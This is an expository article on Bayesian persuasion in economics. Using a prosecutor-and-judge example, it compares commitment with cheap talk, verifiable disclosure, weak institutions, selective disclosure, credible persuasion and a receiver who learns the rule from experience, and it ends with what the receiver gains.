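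For example, suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 thousand dollars, and the project's manager always wants 10 thousand more than the right amount. His director cannot trust him to give an exact figure, because he would inflate it, but she can trust him to say whether the right amount is above or below 30 thousand. If he says "below", she gives him 15 thousand, the average of that range, and if he says "above", she gives him 65 thousand. When the right amount is exactly 30 thousand, he wants 40 thousand, which is equally far from 15 and 65. When it is lower he prefers 15, and when it is higher he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted at least 25 thousand extra, she could learn nothing from what he told her.

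In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium. A sender with commitment may instead reveal less as preferences become more similar. For example, the prosecutor runs a less informative investigation when the judge is more willing to convict.

The prosecutor fails partly because he has only one thing to ask for. A salesman, by contrast, might earn the same commission on either of two products, only one of which suits the customer. She thinks each is equally likely to suit her, and she won't buy one unless she is at least 60 percent sure that it does. She can believe him when he tells her which one suits her, because he gains nothing by naming the wrong one, so he makes a sale every time. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018) applies *Bayesian persuasion*'s method of working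 with the receiver's beliefs to senders who, like the salesman, care only about what the receiver does.

### Verifiable disclosure

Now suppose the prosecutor has conclusive evidence about each defendant, and the judge knows he does. He can show it or keep it to himself. If the evidence proves guilt, he shows it to get a conviction. If he shows nothing, the judge concludes that the evidence proves innocence, because otherwise he would have shown it. She convicts exactly the 30 guilty defendants, as she would if he had to disclose everything.

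Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) developed this argument, which economists call *unravelling*. Milgrom's buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds about his product is unfavourable. The name makes more sense when there are many degrees of good and bad news, as in an example from Little. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they expect it to be. If only sellers above 50 proved their quality, buyers would value a silent seller's product at 25. A seller with a quality of 40 would then rather prove it than be taken for a 25. Once everyone above 25 discloses, buyers value a silent seller's product at only 12.5, so sellers between 12.5 and 25 disclose as well. This continues until every seller with a quality above zero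 has disclosed.

The argument requires the receiver to know that the sender is informed. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* finds that unravelling no longer works when she is unsure what he knows. Suppose we raise the share of guilty defendants in the courtroom example to 60 in 100, so that the judge convicts by default. Suppose also that the prosecutor has conclusive evidence in only a quarter of cases, and the judge can't tell which. Of the 25 defendants he has evidence about, 15 are guilty and 10 are innocent. He shows the evidence against the 15 and says nothing about the 10 or about the other 75, of whom 45 are guilty. The judge therefore hears nothing about 85 defendants, of whom 45, or 53 percent, are guilty. She convicts them all, including the 10 whose innocence the prosecutor could have proved. A disclosure duty like the one in *Brady v. Maryland* would save those 10 from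 conviction, but it would add nothing if the judge always knew that he had the evidence.

### What commitment adds

To get 60 convictions, an informed prosecutor would have to say "g" about the 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and "i" about the other 40. But when one of those 40 is on trial, he would rather say "g".

In cheap talk, nothing stops the prosecutor from reporting "g" about everyone, so the judge expects this and ignores the report. With verifiable evidence, he can't claim proof of guilt against an innocent defendant, but he can decline to comment. If that were enough to get 30 innocent defendants convicted, he would decline to comment on all 70, and the judge would stop convicting in those cases. Either way, he loses the extra convictions because he can't bind himself to give up the convictions of the other 40 innocent defendants. Commitment forces him to give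 them up, so the judge can rely on the 60 reports of "g".

Commitment can leave the judge better or worse informed, depending on what would have happened without it. Under cheap talk, she would have learned nothing about any defendant, whereas now she can be certain that 40 are innocent. Under verifiable disclosure, the sender would have had to reveal which defendants were guilty. Commitment lets him hide some of that information, so she can no longer tell 30 innocent defendants from the 30 guilty ones.

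Little's work shows that the effect of commitment can go either way outside the courtroom too. Suppose an adviser wants a minister to spend more on a programme but also cares somewhat about her making the right decision. She funds the programme in proportion to her probability that it works. Without commitment, the adviser can't be relied on to admit that the programme is useless if he puts more than half the weight on higher spending. With commitment, he would choose full disclosure even if he put 80 or 90 percent of the weight on spending. As with the fine proportional to the probability of guilt, no reporting rule changes the average amount she spends, so only his concern for a good decision affects his choice of rule.

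Little's other example is a sender who can prove his ability only through a costly signal, such as a degree that is easier for able students to earn. If his payoff rises linearly with the receiver's belief that he is able, the gains when he proves himself able and the losses when he doesn't cancel out on average, leaving him with only the cost of the signal. If he could commit in advance, he would commit to sending no signal.

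### Why no other way of communicating does better

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in a broad class of communication games, the sender can never do better on average than he does with commitment. The sender privately observes evidence, which may be conclusive or poor, and then chooses a message. Each message reduces his payoff by an amount, possibly zero, that may depend on what he observed. If the reduction is always zero, the game is cheap talk. If it is zero for truthful messages and infinite for false ones, the game is verifiable disclosure. The class also includes games in which the reduction grows as a lie gets further from the truth, and games like the one with the degree, where good types lose less by sending an impressive message.

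The proof extends the earlier argument that a sender can relabel each report with the action it leads to. Suppose the threat of a perjury charge keeps witnesses honest enough that the judge convicts after some kinds of testimony and acquits after others. A reporting rule can then recommend each verdict as often, in each state, as the original testimony led to it. The judge is willing to follow these recommendations, just as she was when "convict" replaced a fingerprint or DNA match. A sender who can commit to this rule therefore gets the same verdicts as in the original game and avoids any penalty or effort the original messages involved.

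The persuasion model is useful even where nobody can commit. If the judge would otherwise acquit, the share of convictions can't exceed *p*/*t*, whatever the penalties for lying and however the lawyers talk. This limit assumes that the judge is rational, that her prior is correct, and that messages affect her only by informing her. A bribe or a threat would change her payoffs, so the limit would no longer hold.

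### A public test with a private result

Commitment requires the sender to hand over even results that hurt him. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this does not take implausible honesty if he chooses the test in public and cannot forge the result.

Suppose the prosecutor openly orders his best test, but the laboratory sends the result only to him, and he may show it to the judge or withhold it. He shows every "g". He would like to hide an "i", but the judge knows that he has a result and that he would have shown her a "g". She takes his silence to mean "i" and acquits. He gets the same 60 convictions as when he had to report everything.

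Unravelling leaves the prosecutor with 60 convictions here, rather than the 30 he had before, because it brings out only what the sender knows. A prosecutor with conclusive evidence about every defendant can't stop the judge from drawing conclusions from his silence. But if he has publicly chosen a fallible test, he doesn't know which of the 60 defendants with a "g" are innocent, so the judge can't suspect him of hiding that information.

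Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the set of possible outcomes is the same whether the sender must report the test result or may withhold it. Whatever he withholds, the receiver's posteriors average to the prior, and the sender could have produced the same posteriors by choosing a different test and reporting it in full. Being allowed to withhold therefore cannot get him more than the best test honestly reported, and it cannot leave him with less, because he can always show the result.

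The proof assumes that the receiver has a single best action at every belief, which isn't quite true of a judge who is indifferent at a belief of 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that giving the receiver a small amount of private information resolves such ties.

Kamenica doubts that the equivalence matters much, because in most applications the real institution is closer to full commitment than to a game of voluntary disclosure. But the equivalence does show that the sender doesn't need a duty to disclose, provided the receiver knows which test he ran. That knowledge is hard to replace. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) shows that if the sender can choose the test in secret, the outcome depends on how much he can prove.

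### Institutions that supply commitment

Kamenica and Gentzkow list several kinds of real setting in which they consider commitment a reasonable approximation. One is the prosecutor's legal duty to disclose, though it supports the model only partly. They point out in a footnote that a witness might unexpectedly come forward with evidence that helps the accused. *Brady* would oblige the prosecutor to pass it on even though he never chose to look for it. The duty keeps him from hiding what he finds, but it also makes it more important that nothing turns up outside the investigation he designed.

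A rating agency commits itself by publishing its procedure for scoring hospitals, just as a school does by publishing its grading policy. Kamenica adds that if a school sets its policy after seeing how able its students are, the student population must be large. If a class has only five students, an employer might suspect that the school chose generous grades because it had a weak year. With thousands of students, everyone already knows roughly how ability is distributed, so the choice of policy reveals nothing new.

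Organisations also commit themselves to procedures, through contracts or reputation. A firm decides to seek the same information for every employee's performance review, and a university department follows fixed rules about what it will collect before every tenure decision.

Medical research has some of the strictest rules for committing to a test in advance. The major peer-reviewed biomedical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any subjects. Companies testing a drug must also submit the design to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance, and departing from it makes the study invalid. Because registration is public, readers can learn that a trial exists and draw their own conclusions if its result never appears. But registration doesn't ensure that the trial is as informative as it could be. A sponsor who registers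 a weak test and reports the result faithfully has met the condition for commitment, just as the prosecutor does with his fallible test.

In the simplest cases, the receiver knows what the test is and sees the result herself. A soft-drink company that holds a public taste test, or a software company that offers a limited trial version, doesn't need customers to trust its report, but it does decide how much they can learn.

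### The case against assuming it

Many economists and political scientists nevertheless think their colleagues assume commitment too readily. In *The Value of Mediated Communication*, Salamanca Lugo calls the assumption "overly restrictive" and instead studies a sender who communicates through a mediator and must have a reason to be honest with the mediator. Little, who criticizes the assumption's use in political science, reports that Google Scholar results for "Bayesian persuasion" rose between 2012 and 2021 from almost none to nearly as many as for "costly signaling", but that almost all the papers were theoretical. He doubts that commitment explains much of the persuasion political scientists observe. A politician in the last weeks of a campaign, for example, can hardly bind himself not to exaggerate when exaggerating would win votes.

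Little also objects that commitment helps the sender only if his payoff has the right shape, as it does when the receiver acts only if her belief exceeds some threshold, and if he has a fairly good idea of where that threshold is. If he just wants people to think as well of him as possible, commitment may gain him nothing. More broadly, Little complains that the model's main lesson for politics, that people stop believing a sender who claims good news too often, also follows from models without commitment.

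Little does offer several defenses of the model. The results don't always depend on perfect commitment. If the judge expects the prosecutor to change one "i" result in ten to a "g", the prosecutor can order a test that incriminates about 26 innocent defendants instead of 30 and still get his 60 convictions. A sender who deals with many receivers over time may also keep to a rule to protect his reputation. And often the choice concerns a lasting institution. The owner of a partisan television channel sets general guidance on how far to slant the news, rather than deciding how to cover each story, and viewers come to know that guidance. He finds commitment plausible in that case, and also when someone commissions a study whose result the receiver is bound to see.

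These replies make a good case for the model for schools, laboratories, registries and perhaps broadcasters, but a much weaker one for people who are simply talking to each other. Little warns that a modeller who uses commitment as a convenient stand-in for reputation has not shown that commitment is what makes people believe the sender. Kamenica and Gentzkow can answer that their result still gives an upper limit on what any sender could gain, but a sender may actually gain far less. In the courtroom example, the limit is 60 convictions, while a prosecutor who can only talk gets none.

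## What happens when commitment is partial or the rule is not seen

Most real senders commit only partially. A laboratory may usually report what it finds but sometimes give way to pressure. A drug company may publish its registered trial but withhold others. Economists have modelled several such weaknesses in commitment. In the courtroom example, some of them do not reduce the prosecutor's convictions at all, but one can eliminate every conviction.

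### A laboratory that sometimes gives way

Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study a sender who announces a reporting rule but relies on an institution to carry it out. With probability *χ*, called the sender's *credibility*, the institution resists pressure and the report follows the announced rule. Otherwise the sender learns the state and chooses the report himself. The receiver sees the report but can't tell which way it was produced. The model is Bayesian persuasion when *χ* is 1 and cheap talk when *χ* is 0.

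Suppose the prosecutor announces his usual test, which gives "g" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent, but the judge knows that his credibility is 0.8. If "g" leads to conviction, he will send "g" whenever he controls the report. Of the 70 innocent defendants, 14 get a "g" from him and 24 of the other 56 get one from the laboratory. In total, 38 innocent and 30 guilty defendants get a "g". The judge's posterior after "g" is therefore about 0.44, so she acquits everyone.

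He can repair the damage by announcing a stricter test. If the laboratory gives "g" to only 2/7 of the innocent, it incriminates 16 of the 56. Together with his own 14, that makes 30 again, and the judge convicts 60 defendants as before. In general he needs the laboratory's false positives and his own to add up to the old rate of 3/7. If *q* is the laboratory's rate for innocent defendants, then

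*χq* + (1 − *χ*) = 3/7, so *q* = 1 − 4/(7*χ*)

This rate reaches zero when *χ* is 4/7. The figures per 100 defendants are these:

| Credibility | Innocent with "g" from the laboratory | Innocent with "g" from the prosecutor | Guilty with "g" | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 14 | 30 | 60 |
| 4/7 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 35 | 30 | 0 |

The prosecutor loses nothing as long as his credibility is at least 4/7, because he can offset each false report of his own by removing one of the laboratory's. At 4/7 the announced test is already perfect, so it has no false reports left for him to remove. If his credibility falls any further, the innocent defendants with a "g" outnumber the guilty ones. The judge can't tell them apart, so she convicts none of them.

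The prosecutor would gladly settle for 50 convictions at that point, but to get them he would have to promise to send "g" less often when he controls the report, and he can't make that promise. Announcing a second incriminating report that only the laboratory would use doesn't help either, because he would send that one too if the judge convicted on it.

The same calculation works for any prior and threshold. The sender keeps his full payoff as long as his credibility is at least 1 − *q*, where *q* is now the rate at which his best rule under full commitment gives "g" in the unfavourable state. He needs more credibility when the receiver's threshold is higher. If the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9, the prosecutor's best rule has a false positive rate of just 1/21, so he needs a credibility of about 0.95 to persuade her of anything. If she convicts at 0.4,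 he needs a credibility of only 0.36.

Lipnowski and colleagues also let credibility depend on the state. In the courtroom example, only interference in innocent defendants' cases matters, because guilty defendants get a "g" report anyway.

Their general theorem adapts the concave closure to a sender who cares only about the receiver's action. Whenever the sender controls the report, he sends one of those that bring him his highest payoff. In each state, these top reports must therefore occur at least as often as he controls the report in that state. Because no other report can bring him more, the theorem caps his payoff curve at the payoff from the top reports before drawing the closure for the rest.

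The decline can be more gradual when the receiver has more than two actions. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest and has the central bank report on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if its probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, 1 if it is between 1/4 and 3/4, and nothing below that. With full credibility, the leader's best report moves the firm's probability to 3/4 or 1/4 equally often, so the firm invests 1.5 on average. He can keep that average as long as his credibility is at least 3/4. When credibility is between 2/3 and 3/4, the average is 2*χ*, because the bank must sometimes report that the economy is certainly bad, and then the firm invests nothing. Below 2/3, the average drops from 1.33 to 1, which is what the firm would invest without a report.

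The firm's expected profit is 0.25 when the bank is fully credible, the same as with no report, but rises to 0.33 when credibility falls to 2/3. Lipnowski and colleagues call this "productive mistrust." With the weaker bank, the leader has to release bad news he would otherwise have hidden, so that his good news stays believable. The judge gets no such benefit. An "i" already proved innocence, so the prosecutor had no bad news to hide, and his own false reports exactly replace those he removes from the test.

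Sudden collapses are common in this model. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever commitment helps the sender, a collapse occurs at some prior and some level of credibility. But it almost never occurs right next to full credibility. The exceptions are cases like a judge who convicts only if she is certain of guilt. The slightest chance of interference then makes certainty impossible, and the prosecutor goes from 30 convictions to none. A judge with any lower threshold can tolerate some doubt. The persuasion model's answer is therefore usually reliable for an institution known to be almost fully trustworthy, but not for one known only to be fairly trustworthy.

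### Further tests in private

A sender may also report one test faithfully and then look for more evidence. Drug companies, for instance, can run further trials after approval without registering them. The law requires the companies to report all the results, but many are late. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) cites a count of 4,209 trials due to report to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2018 and 2019, of which about 41 percent met the one-year deadline.

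In one model, the sender cares only about the receiver's action. He first runs a test in public, and both sides see the result. He may then run more tests in private, up to a limit that only he knows, and show the receiver whichever results he likes. He can't forge a result, but she can't see the tests he hides or how many he ran.

Being able to run extra tests does not hurt the sender if the receiver knows how many he can run. Suppose she knows that he can run exactly one more. He can run an uninformative test and show her the result, which proves that he has hidden nothing. Dai and colleagues show that he then gets his full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

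If the judge doesn't know the limit, the outcome depends on whether the prosecutor would want to run another test after seeing the result of his best public test. In the original courtroom example, he wouldn't. After an "i", the judge is certain of innocence, so no further test could prove guilt. After a "g", she already convicts, which is the best result he can get. So there is an equilibrium with 60 convictions whatever she believes about the limit.

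The answer changes if the judge can choose between sentences, as in Dai and colleagues' main example. Suppose she acquits when the probability of guilt is below 1/3, imposes two years from 1/3 to 2/3, and imposes three years above that. The prosecutor wants to maximize the total years imposed. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, his best public test gives "g" to all 30 and to 60 innocent defendants, so a "g" means the probability of guilt is exactly 1/3. The judge then sentences 90 people to two years each, for a total of 180 years, compared with 90 under full disclosure.

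Now he has a reason to keep testing after a "g", because proof of guilt adds a year to the sentence. He can privately run a conclusive test and show the result only if it proves guilt. If he can run this test half the time, he proves the guilt of 15 defendants. The judge hears nothing more about the other 75 with a "g". Only 15 of them are guilty, a probability of 0.2, so she acquits them all. Dai and colleagues prove that he can't get the full 180 years in any equilibrium, even if he changes the public test.

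Dai and colleagues call a belief *credible* if the sender would gain nothing by proving to the receiver any state she still considers possible. In the example with two prison sentences, the belief of 1/3 is not credible, because proof of guilt would add a year. When the best public test produces a belief that is not credible, a receiver who is sufficiently unsure of the limit on the sender's tests can deny him part of his payoff. They reason that a sender who can run one more test than another could copy everything the other does and then add a conclusive test. If the best test's beliefs keep occurring, each additional test raises his payoff by at least some fixed amount. Payoffs have a ceiling, so this can't continue through a long list of possible limits. With only a few possible limits he may still get the full payoff, and if she is almost certain of the limit he can get nearly all of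 it.

A prosecutor who can't forge evidence, unlike one with low credibility, can always get the full-disclosure payoff by running a conclusive test in public. In the original courtroom, that payoff is 30 convictions. He may have to settle for it if the judge thinks there could be any number of hidden tests. In one equilibrium, she treats anything short of proof as a sign that he is hiding evidence of innocence. Both 60 and 30 convictions are then possible, depending on how suspicious she is expected to be.

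### When every test is private

Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, remove the public test as well. Their sender designs and runs all his tests in private, then shows the receiver whichever results he chooses. She knows only that he could run at least one test. He still can't forge results, and when he shows her one, she learns which test it came from.

The sender can still reach his full-commitment payoff in some equilibrium if he cares only about the receiver's action. Suppose the prosecutor can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. He uses a test that gives "g" for every guilty defendant and for 3/11 of the innocent, about 19 of the 70. He repeats it as often as he can and shows the judge one "g" if he has any. Because he repeats the test, 30 innocent defendants get at least one "g". The judge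 convicts all 60 defendants for whom he shows a "g".

If the judge took a single "g" from this test at face value, her probability of guilt would rise to 0.61. She rightly lowers it to 0.5 because the prosecutor may have hidden other results, though this discount would be a mistake under full commitment. He allows for her suspicion by using a stricter test, as he did when his credibility was low. He has no reason to use a different test, because she acquits if he shows her anything else.

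When the sender's wishes depend on the state, a result can mean the opposite of what it seems to. One of Arieli and Stewart's examples amounts to a forecaster whose client bets on one of two equally likely outcomes. He wants her to bet moderately on the right one, but she will bet too much if she is more than two-thirds sure. He can run three tests. He uses the first to learn the true outcome and never shows her that test. He runs the other two with a method that names the true outcome only 42 percent of the time, and if either run names it, he shows her that run. This happens two-thirds of the time, so she should bet on whatever outcome he shows her, even though a single run of the method is wrong more often than right.

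The prosecutor can get 60 convictions only if he can always run a test. To reach 60 he must get every guilty defendant convicted, including any he couldn't test. The judge would then have to convict when he shows her nothing, but then he would hide every "i". Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender who cares only about the action can have some chance of having no test without losing anything, but only up to a limit. The limit is the lowest probability, across the states, with which his best rule leads to the worst action it ever produces. In the courtroom that is the probability of acquitting a guilty defendant, which is zero. Any chance of having no test therefore loses him some convictions, though few if the chance is small. If he can't test one defendant in ten, he can still get 54 convictions.

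The two papers reach the same result for the courtroom but different results for the judge with two sentences. Dai and colleagues find that the prosecutor can lose part of his 180 years, whereas under Arieli and Stewart's main theorem he can keep them all, even though he starts with less commitment.

The difference comes from what each paper allows the judge to believe when the prosecutor shows her something she didn't expect. Arieli and Stewart use weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which doesn't restrict these beliefs. The judge may respond to unexpected proof of guilt by acquitting, so the prosecutor has no reason to look for it. Dai and colleagues require her to accept the proof, so he can use it to get a third year, and the equilibrium no longer holds.

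A rational judge seems to have no reason to ignore conclusive proof, however it reached her, because no hidden result could make a defendant innocent once another result has ruled that out. Arieli and Stewart also consider requiring the receiver to believe such proof. They show that their result still holds if the receiver can punish the sender without disbelieving any proof. For a sender who cares only about the action, this condition is equivalent to Dai and colleagues' requirement that his best rule produce only credible beliefs.

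Accepting proof makes no difference if no test can rule out a state completely. A judge who sees only strong evidence of guilt can suppose that the prosecutor is hiding even stronger evidence of innocence. So the more optimistic answer for the sender is easier to defend where evidence is always open to some doubt.

### Swaps that leave the totals unchanged

Receivers often can't check how a sender treated each case, but they can see how often he sent each report. Many universities publish how many students got each grade, and anyone can count a rating agency's top ratings. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study a sender who can depart from his announced rule as long as each report occurs as often as he said it would. If the totals differ from what he announced, the receiver can punish him by treating his reports as uninformative.

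They apply the courtroom example's numbers to a used-car seller. Thirty of every 100 cars are good, and a buyer wants a car only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.5. The seller's best rule passes all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones. But he can secretly fail all the good cars and pass 60 bad ones instead. Buyers still see 60 passes and 40 fails. If they keep buying the cars that pass, he sells as many as before but keeps the good ones, which are worth more to him than the bad ones.

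Rational buyers expect this, and Lin and Liu show that no other rule can help the seller. If a report persuades people to buy, the cars that get it must include a larger share of good ones than the cars that get some report that doesn't persuade them. The seller can always gain by swapping a good car from the first group with a bad one from the second. So he can't credibly tell buyers anything useful, and he sells no cars.

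A school with the same proportions of able and less able students can keep to its rule. Employers hire the 60 who pass, and the school would like all its students to get jobs but gains more from placing an able one. If it swapped an able student who passed with a less able one who failed, it would only hurt itself. To compare the two senders with the prosecutor, take one favourable case that gets the good report and one unfavourable case that gets the bad report, and add up the sender's payoffs:

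| Sender | Payoff from the two cases as announced | Payoff after swapping their reports |
|---|---|---|
| Car seller | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| School | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Prosecutor | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

With more states and actions, a sender might swap reports in a circle among three or more cases. Lin and Liu prove that he will keep to a rule if and only if no such swap raises his total payoff. Economists call this condition *cyclical monotonicity*.

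The prosecutor passes the test because he doesn't care which defendants the judge convicts. Any sender who cares only about the receiver's action passes it too. Publishing the totals is therefore worth as much to the prosecutor as full commitment. A judge who can check that the prosecutor reports "g" for exactly 60 defendants in 100 may convict all 60.

However, he has no reason to be honest about which 60, so even a slight preference could determine whether he is. A prosecutor who would rather not convict the innocent behaves like the school. One who wants to protect guilty informants could behave like the car seller, and then the judge should ignore him.

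Lin and Liu construct an example with four actions where the sender and receiver both prefer higher actions in the higher state, yet the sender gains nothing from any rule he would keep. With only two actions, this shared preference is enough to preserve his full-commitment payoff.

Lin and Liu also examine a market where buyers compete on price. A seller who could commit would reveal the quality of every car, because buyers value each one more than he does and would pay what it is worth to them. If buyers see only the totals, he can't do better than saying nothing. These results assume so many cases that chance variation in the number of good ones disappears, but Lin and Liu show that the results hold approximately when the number of cases is large but finite.

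### When the receiver is indifferent

In the original courtroom example, the prosecutor doesn't have to rely on the judge to settle ties in his favour, because he can incriminate one fewer innocent defendant. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) ask when a sender can similarly avoid relying on favourable tie-breaking by providing a little more information.

In a variant of the courtroom example, the judge can sentence a convicted murderer to life imprisonment or death, and she considers the two equally just. The prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 from a life sentence and 0 from an acquittal, but he considers the death penalty immoral and gets −1 from it. The prior probability of guilt is 0.25, so his usual test would produce a conviction half the time. If the judge always chooses life imprisonment, his average payoff is 0.5. If she always chooses death, it is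 −0.5, and he would do better not to investigate.

More evidence can't help him, because she is indifferent between the two sentences even when she is certain of guilt. Depending on how she chooses, his equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

Lipnowski and colleagues show that, with finitely many states and actions, the problem can't arise if every action that is ever best for the receiver is the only best one at some belief. This condition holds for almost all payoffs, including those in the original courtroom, where conviction is strictly best at any probability above 0.5. When it does, the sender gets the same payoff in every equilibrium. In an extension of the model, this payoff is also robust to a small chance that he tampers with the result. The assumption about ties is therefore usually harmless, provided that the receiver knows the rule exactly.

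### Learning the rule from experience

A receiver who hasn't read the rule may have to work it out from past cases. An employer might learn what a school's grades mean by seeing how its graduates perform. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who keeps to one rule while the receiver learns it over many rounds. The receiver discovers the true state after each round. When she gets a report, she takes the frequency of each state in earlier rounds with the same report as her posterior, and chooses the best action given that posterior.

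The prosecutor's best test does badly with such a judge. Suppose she has seen 25 earlier defendants with a "g". Each had a one-half chance of being guilty, so she is as likely to have seen fewer than 13 guilty ones as 13 or more. She convicts only half the time when she sees a "g", and he averages 30 convictions per 100 defendants instead of 60. Full disclosure would also get him 30, and she would learn that rule almost immediately. More experience with his best test hardly helps him. Even after she has seen 100 earlier cases with a "g", he averages only 32, because the true share of guilty defendants among those with a "g" is exactly her threshold for convicting.

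The prosecutor does much better with a test that gives "g" to 20 innocent defendants instead of 30. Of the 50 defendants with a "g", 60 percent are then guilty, so a judge who knew the rule would convict all 50. A judge who has only seen 25 earlier cases convicts 42 on average, and one who has seen 100 convicts 49. Giving up a single innocent defendant to break a tie is no longer enough, because the prosecutor has to leave a margin that is large compared with the judge's likely errors.

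Probine and colleagues give a general limit on what the sender loses. If his payoffs lie between 0 and 1, his expected loss in round *k*, compared with a receiver who knows the rule, is at most

Σ √(*P*(*s*)/*k*) × *ν*(*s*)/*d*(*s*), summed over all reports *s*.

Here *P*(*s*) is how often report *s* occurs, *ν*(*s*) measures how uncertain the state remains after it, and *d*(*s*) is the distance from the true posterior to the nearest belief at which the receiver would change her action. For a given rule, the limit shrinks as the receiver gains experience. It is larger when the sender uses many reports equally often, because the receiver then sees fewer examples of each. For the prosecutor's best test, *d* is zero after a "g", so the formula gives him no protection.

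Learning can also take a very long time. Probine and colleagues construct a family of problems with *n* states in which the sender needs about *n* different reports. The sender's best rule in these problems puts every posterior on the edge of a region where the receiver does what the sender wants. The number of rounds the sender needs to come within 1/*n* of his full payoff grows at least as fast as *n*⁴. In a similar game without reports, where the other side has to learn only one set of probabilities, a number of rounds proportional to *n*³ log *n* is enough.

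These figures apply to a learner who takes past frequencies at face value, without allowing for how few cases she has seen, and who finds out the truth every time. Judges rarely find out the truth, and employers find out more often, but usually only about the people they hire.

A sender who expects to face such a learner can design his rule for her. Probine and colleagues try two methods. One adjusts the rule step by step, using simulations of what the receiver will have learned. The other designs the rule for a receiver who makes more mistakes when two actions are nearly equally good, which pushes her posteriors away from the thresholds where she switches actions. In a test problem with four states, the simulations worked better up to about 300 rounds, and the second method did well after that. Both did better than the rule that would be best if she already knew the rule.

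Another application of the simulation method is safety alerts in a city with 40 locations. Each day, one of 20 possible incidents affects 10 of the locations. The planner wants visitors to stay as far from the incident as possible, while visitors want to be near the centre but not at the incident itself. If visitors knew the rule, the planner would get his benefit from four alerts. When he designs the rule for visitors who don't know it but have 100 rounds of experience, nearly all of his benefit comes from two alerts, each of which makes the best place to go clearer to them.

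## What the receiver gains, and whether she has been deceived

If the judge hears nothing, she acquits everyone and is right about the 70 of every 100 defendants who are innocent. Under the prosecutor's best investigation, she convicts 30 guilty defendants and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is again right 70 times. Full disclosure would make her right every time. The investigation gains the prosecutor 60 convictions but gains the judge nothing, because she still makes 30 mistakes. She now convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones.

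The result is the same if she considers one mistake worse than the other. A judge who convicts only at a probability of 0.9 in effect treats a wrongful conviction as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. The prosecutor's best test gets her to convict the 30 guilty defendants and, on average, 3⅓ innocent ones. Those wrongful convictions are exactly as bad for her as the 30 wrongful acquittals they replace.

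The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's reports. After a "g", she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and after any other report she acquits, so her average payoff is the same as if she acquitted everyone.

### Why she cannot lose on average

A lone receiver who knows the rule can't do worse on average than she would with no report. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) gives the standard argument that she can always ignore the report and take her default action.

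We can draw the same argument as a graph. For any fixed action, the receiver's expected payoff is a straight line in her belief. As the probability of guilt rises, the judge's expected payoff from acquitting falls from 1 to 0, and her expected payoff from convicting rises from 0 to 1. She picks the action with the higher expected payoff, so her payoff curve is V-shaped, with its lowest point where the probability of guilt is 0.5. A curve made from the highest of several straight lines is convex, so spreading her beliefs around the prior can raise her average payoff but never lower it.

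The graph also shows that she gains from a report only if it sometimes makes her strictly prefer a different action. The prosecutor's best test moves her belief to 0 or 0.5. Both lie on the same arm of the V as her prior of 0.3, so her average chance of being right stays at 0.7. His fallible test, which matched 90 percent of the guilty and 20 percent of the innocent, moves her belief to 0.05 or 0.66. These lie on opposite arms, and she is then right about 83 defendants in 100.

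In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved more generally that if adding noise to test A's results can reproduce test B's, every decision-maker does at least as well with A as with B. Full disclosure is therefore at least as good for the receiver as any other rule. Many pairs of tests can't be ranked this way, including the prosecutor's two. The judge prefers the fallible one, but someone who would acquit only if the probability of guilt were below 0.04 would prefer the other, because only that one can prove innocence.

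### How much the sender keeps

Several receivers from earlier examples do no better than the judge:

| Receiver and payoff | No report | Sender's best rule | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: right verdicts per 100 | 70 | 70 | 100 |
| Car buyer: average value, counting 0.7 if she doesn't buy | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.745 |
| Firm the government wants to invest: average profit | 0 | 0 | 0.275 |
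| Investor choosing between two stocks: average short-term return | about 1 | about 1 | 1.44 |

In the car example, customers who buy expect a value of exactly 0.7, which is what they would get by not buying. Kamenica and Gentzkow observe that the seller takes all the consumer surplus, everything buyers could have gained from the information. They add that this would not happen if the seller had to choose from a limited family of tests, as earlier models assumed.

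Limiting the sender's choice can help the receiver a great deal. If the law allowed only a conclusive investigation or none, the prosecutor would choose the conclusive one, since 30 convictions are better than none, and the judge would always be right. Kamenica cites work by Ichihashi that finds which set of permitted rules is best for a receiver with two actions.

The receiver may also gain without any such limit. A lobbyist whose ideal policy moves closely enough with the public interest tells the politician everything, so she gets the full benefit of the information. But when there are two actions and the sender always wants the one the receiver would not take by default, his best reporting rule leaves her no better off than if she had received no report.

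Because the judge is indifferent, any further evidence is valuable to her. If a clerk could clear 5 of the 30 innocent defendants with a "g", she would be right 75 times instead of 70. But a prosecutor who expected her to check might design a different investigation. Kamenica reports that the option to gather more information at a cost can leave a receiver better or worse off.

### When the guarantee fails

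The guarantee assumes that the receiver knows the rule. Suppose the judge thinks the investigation gives "g" to 30 innocent defendants when it actually gives "g" to 50. She convicts 80 people and is right about only 50 of the 100 defendants, so she would have done better to ignore the evidence.

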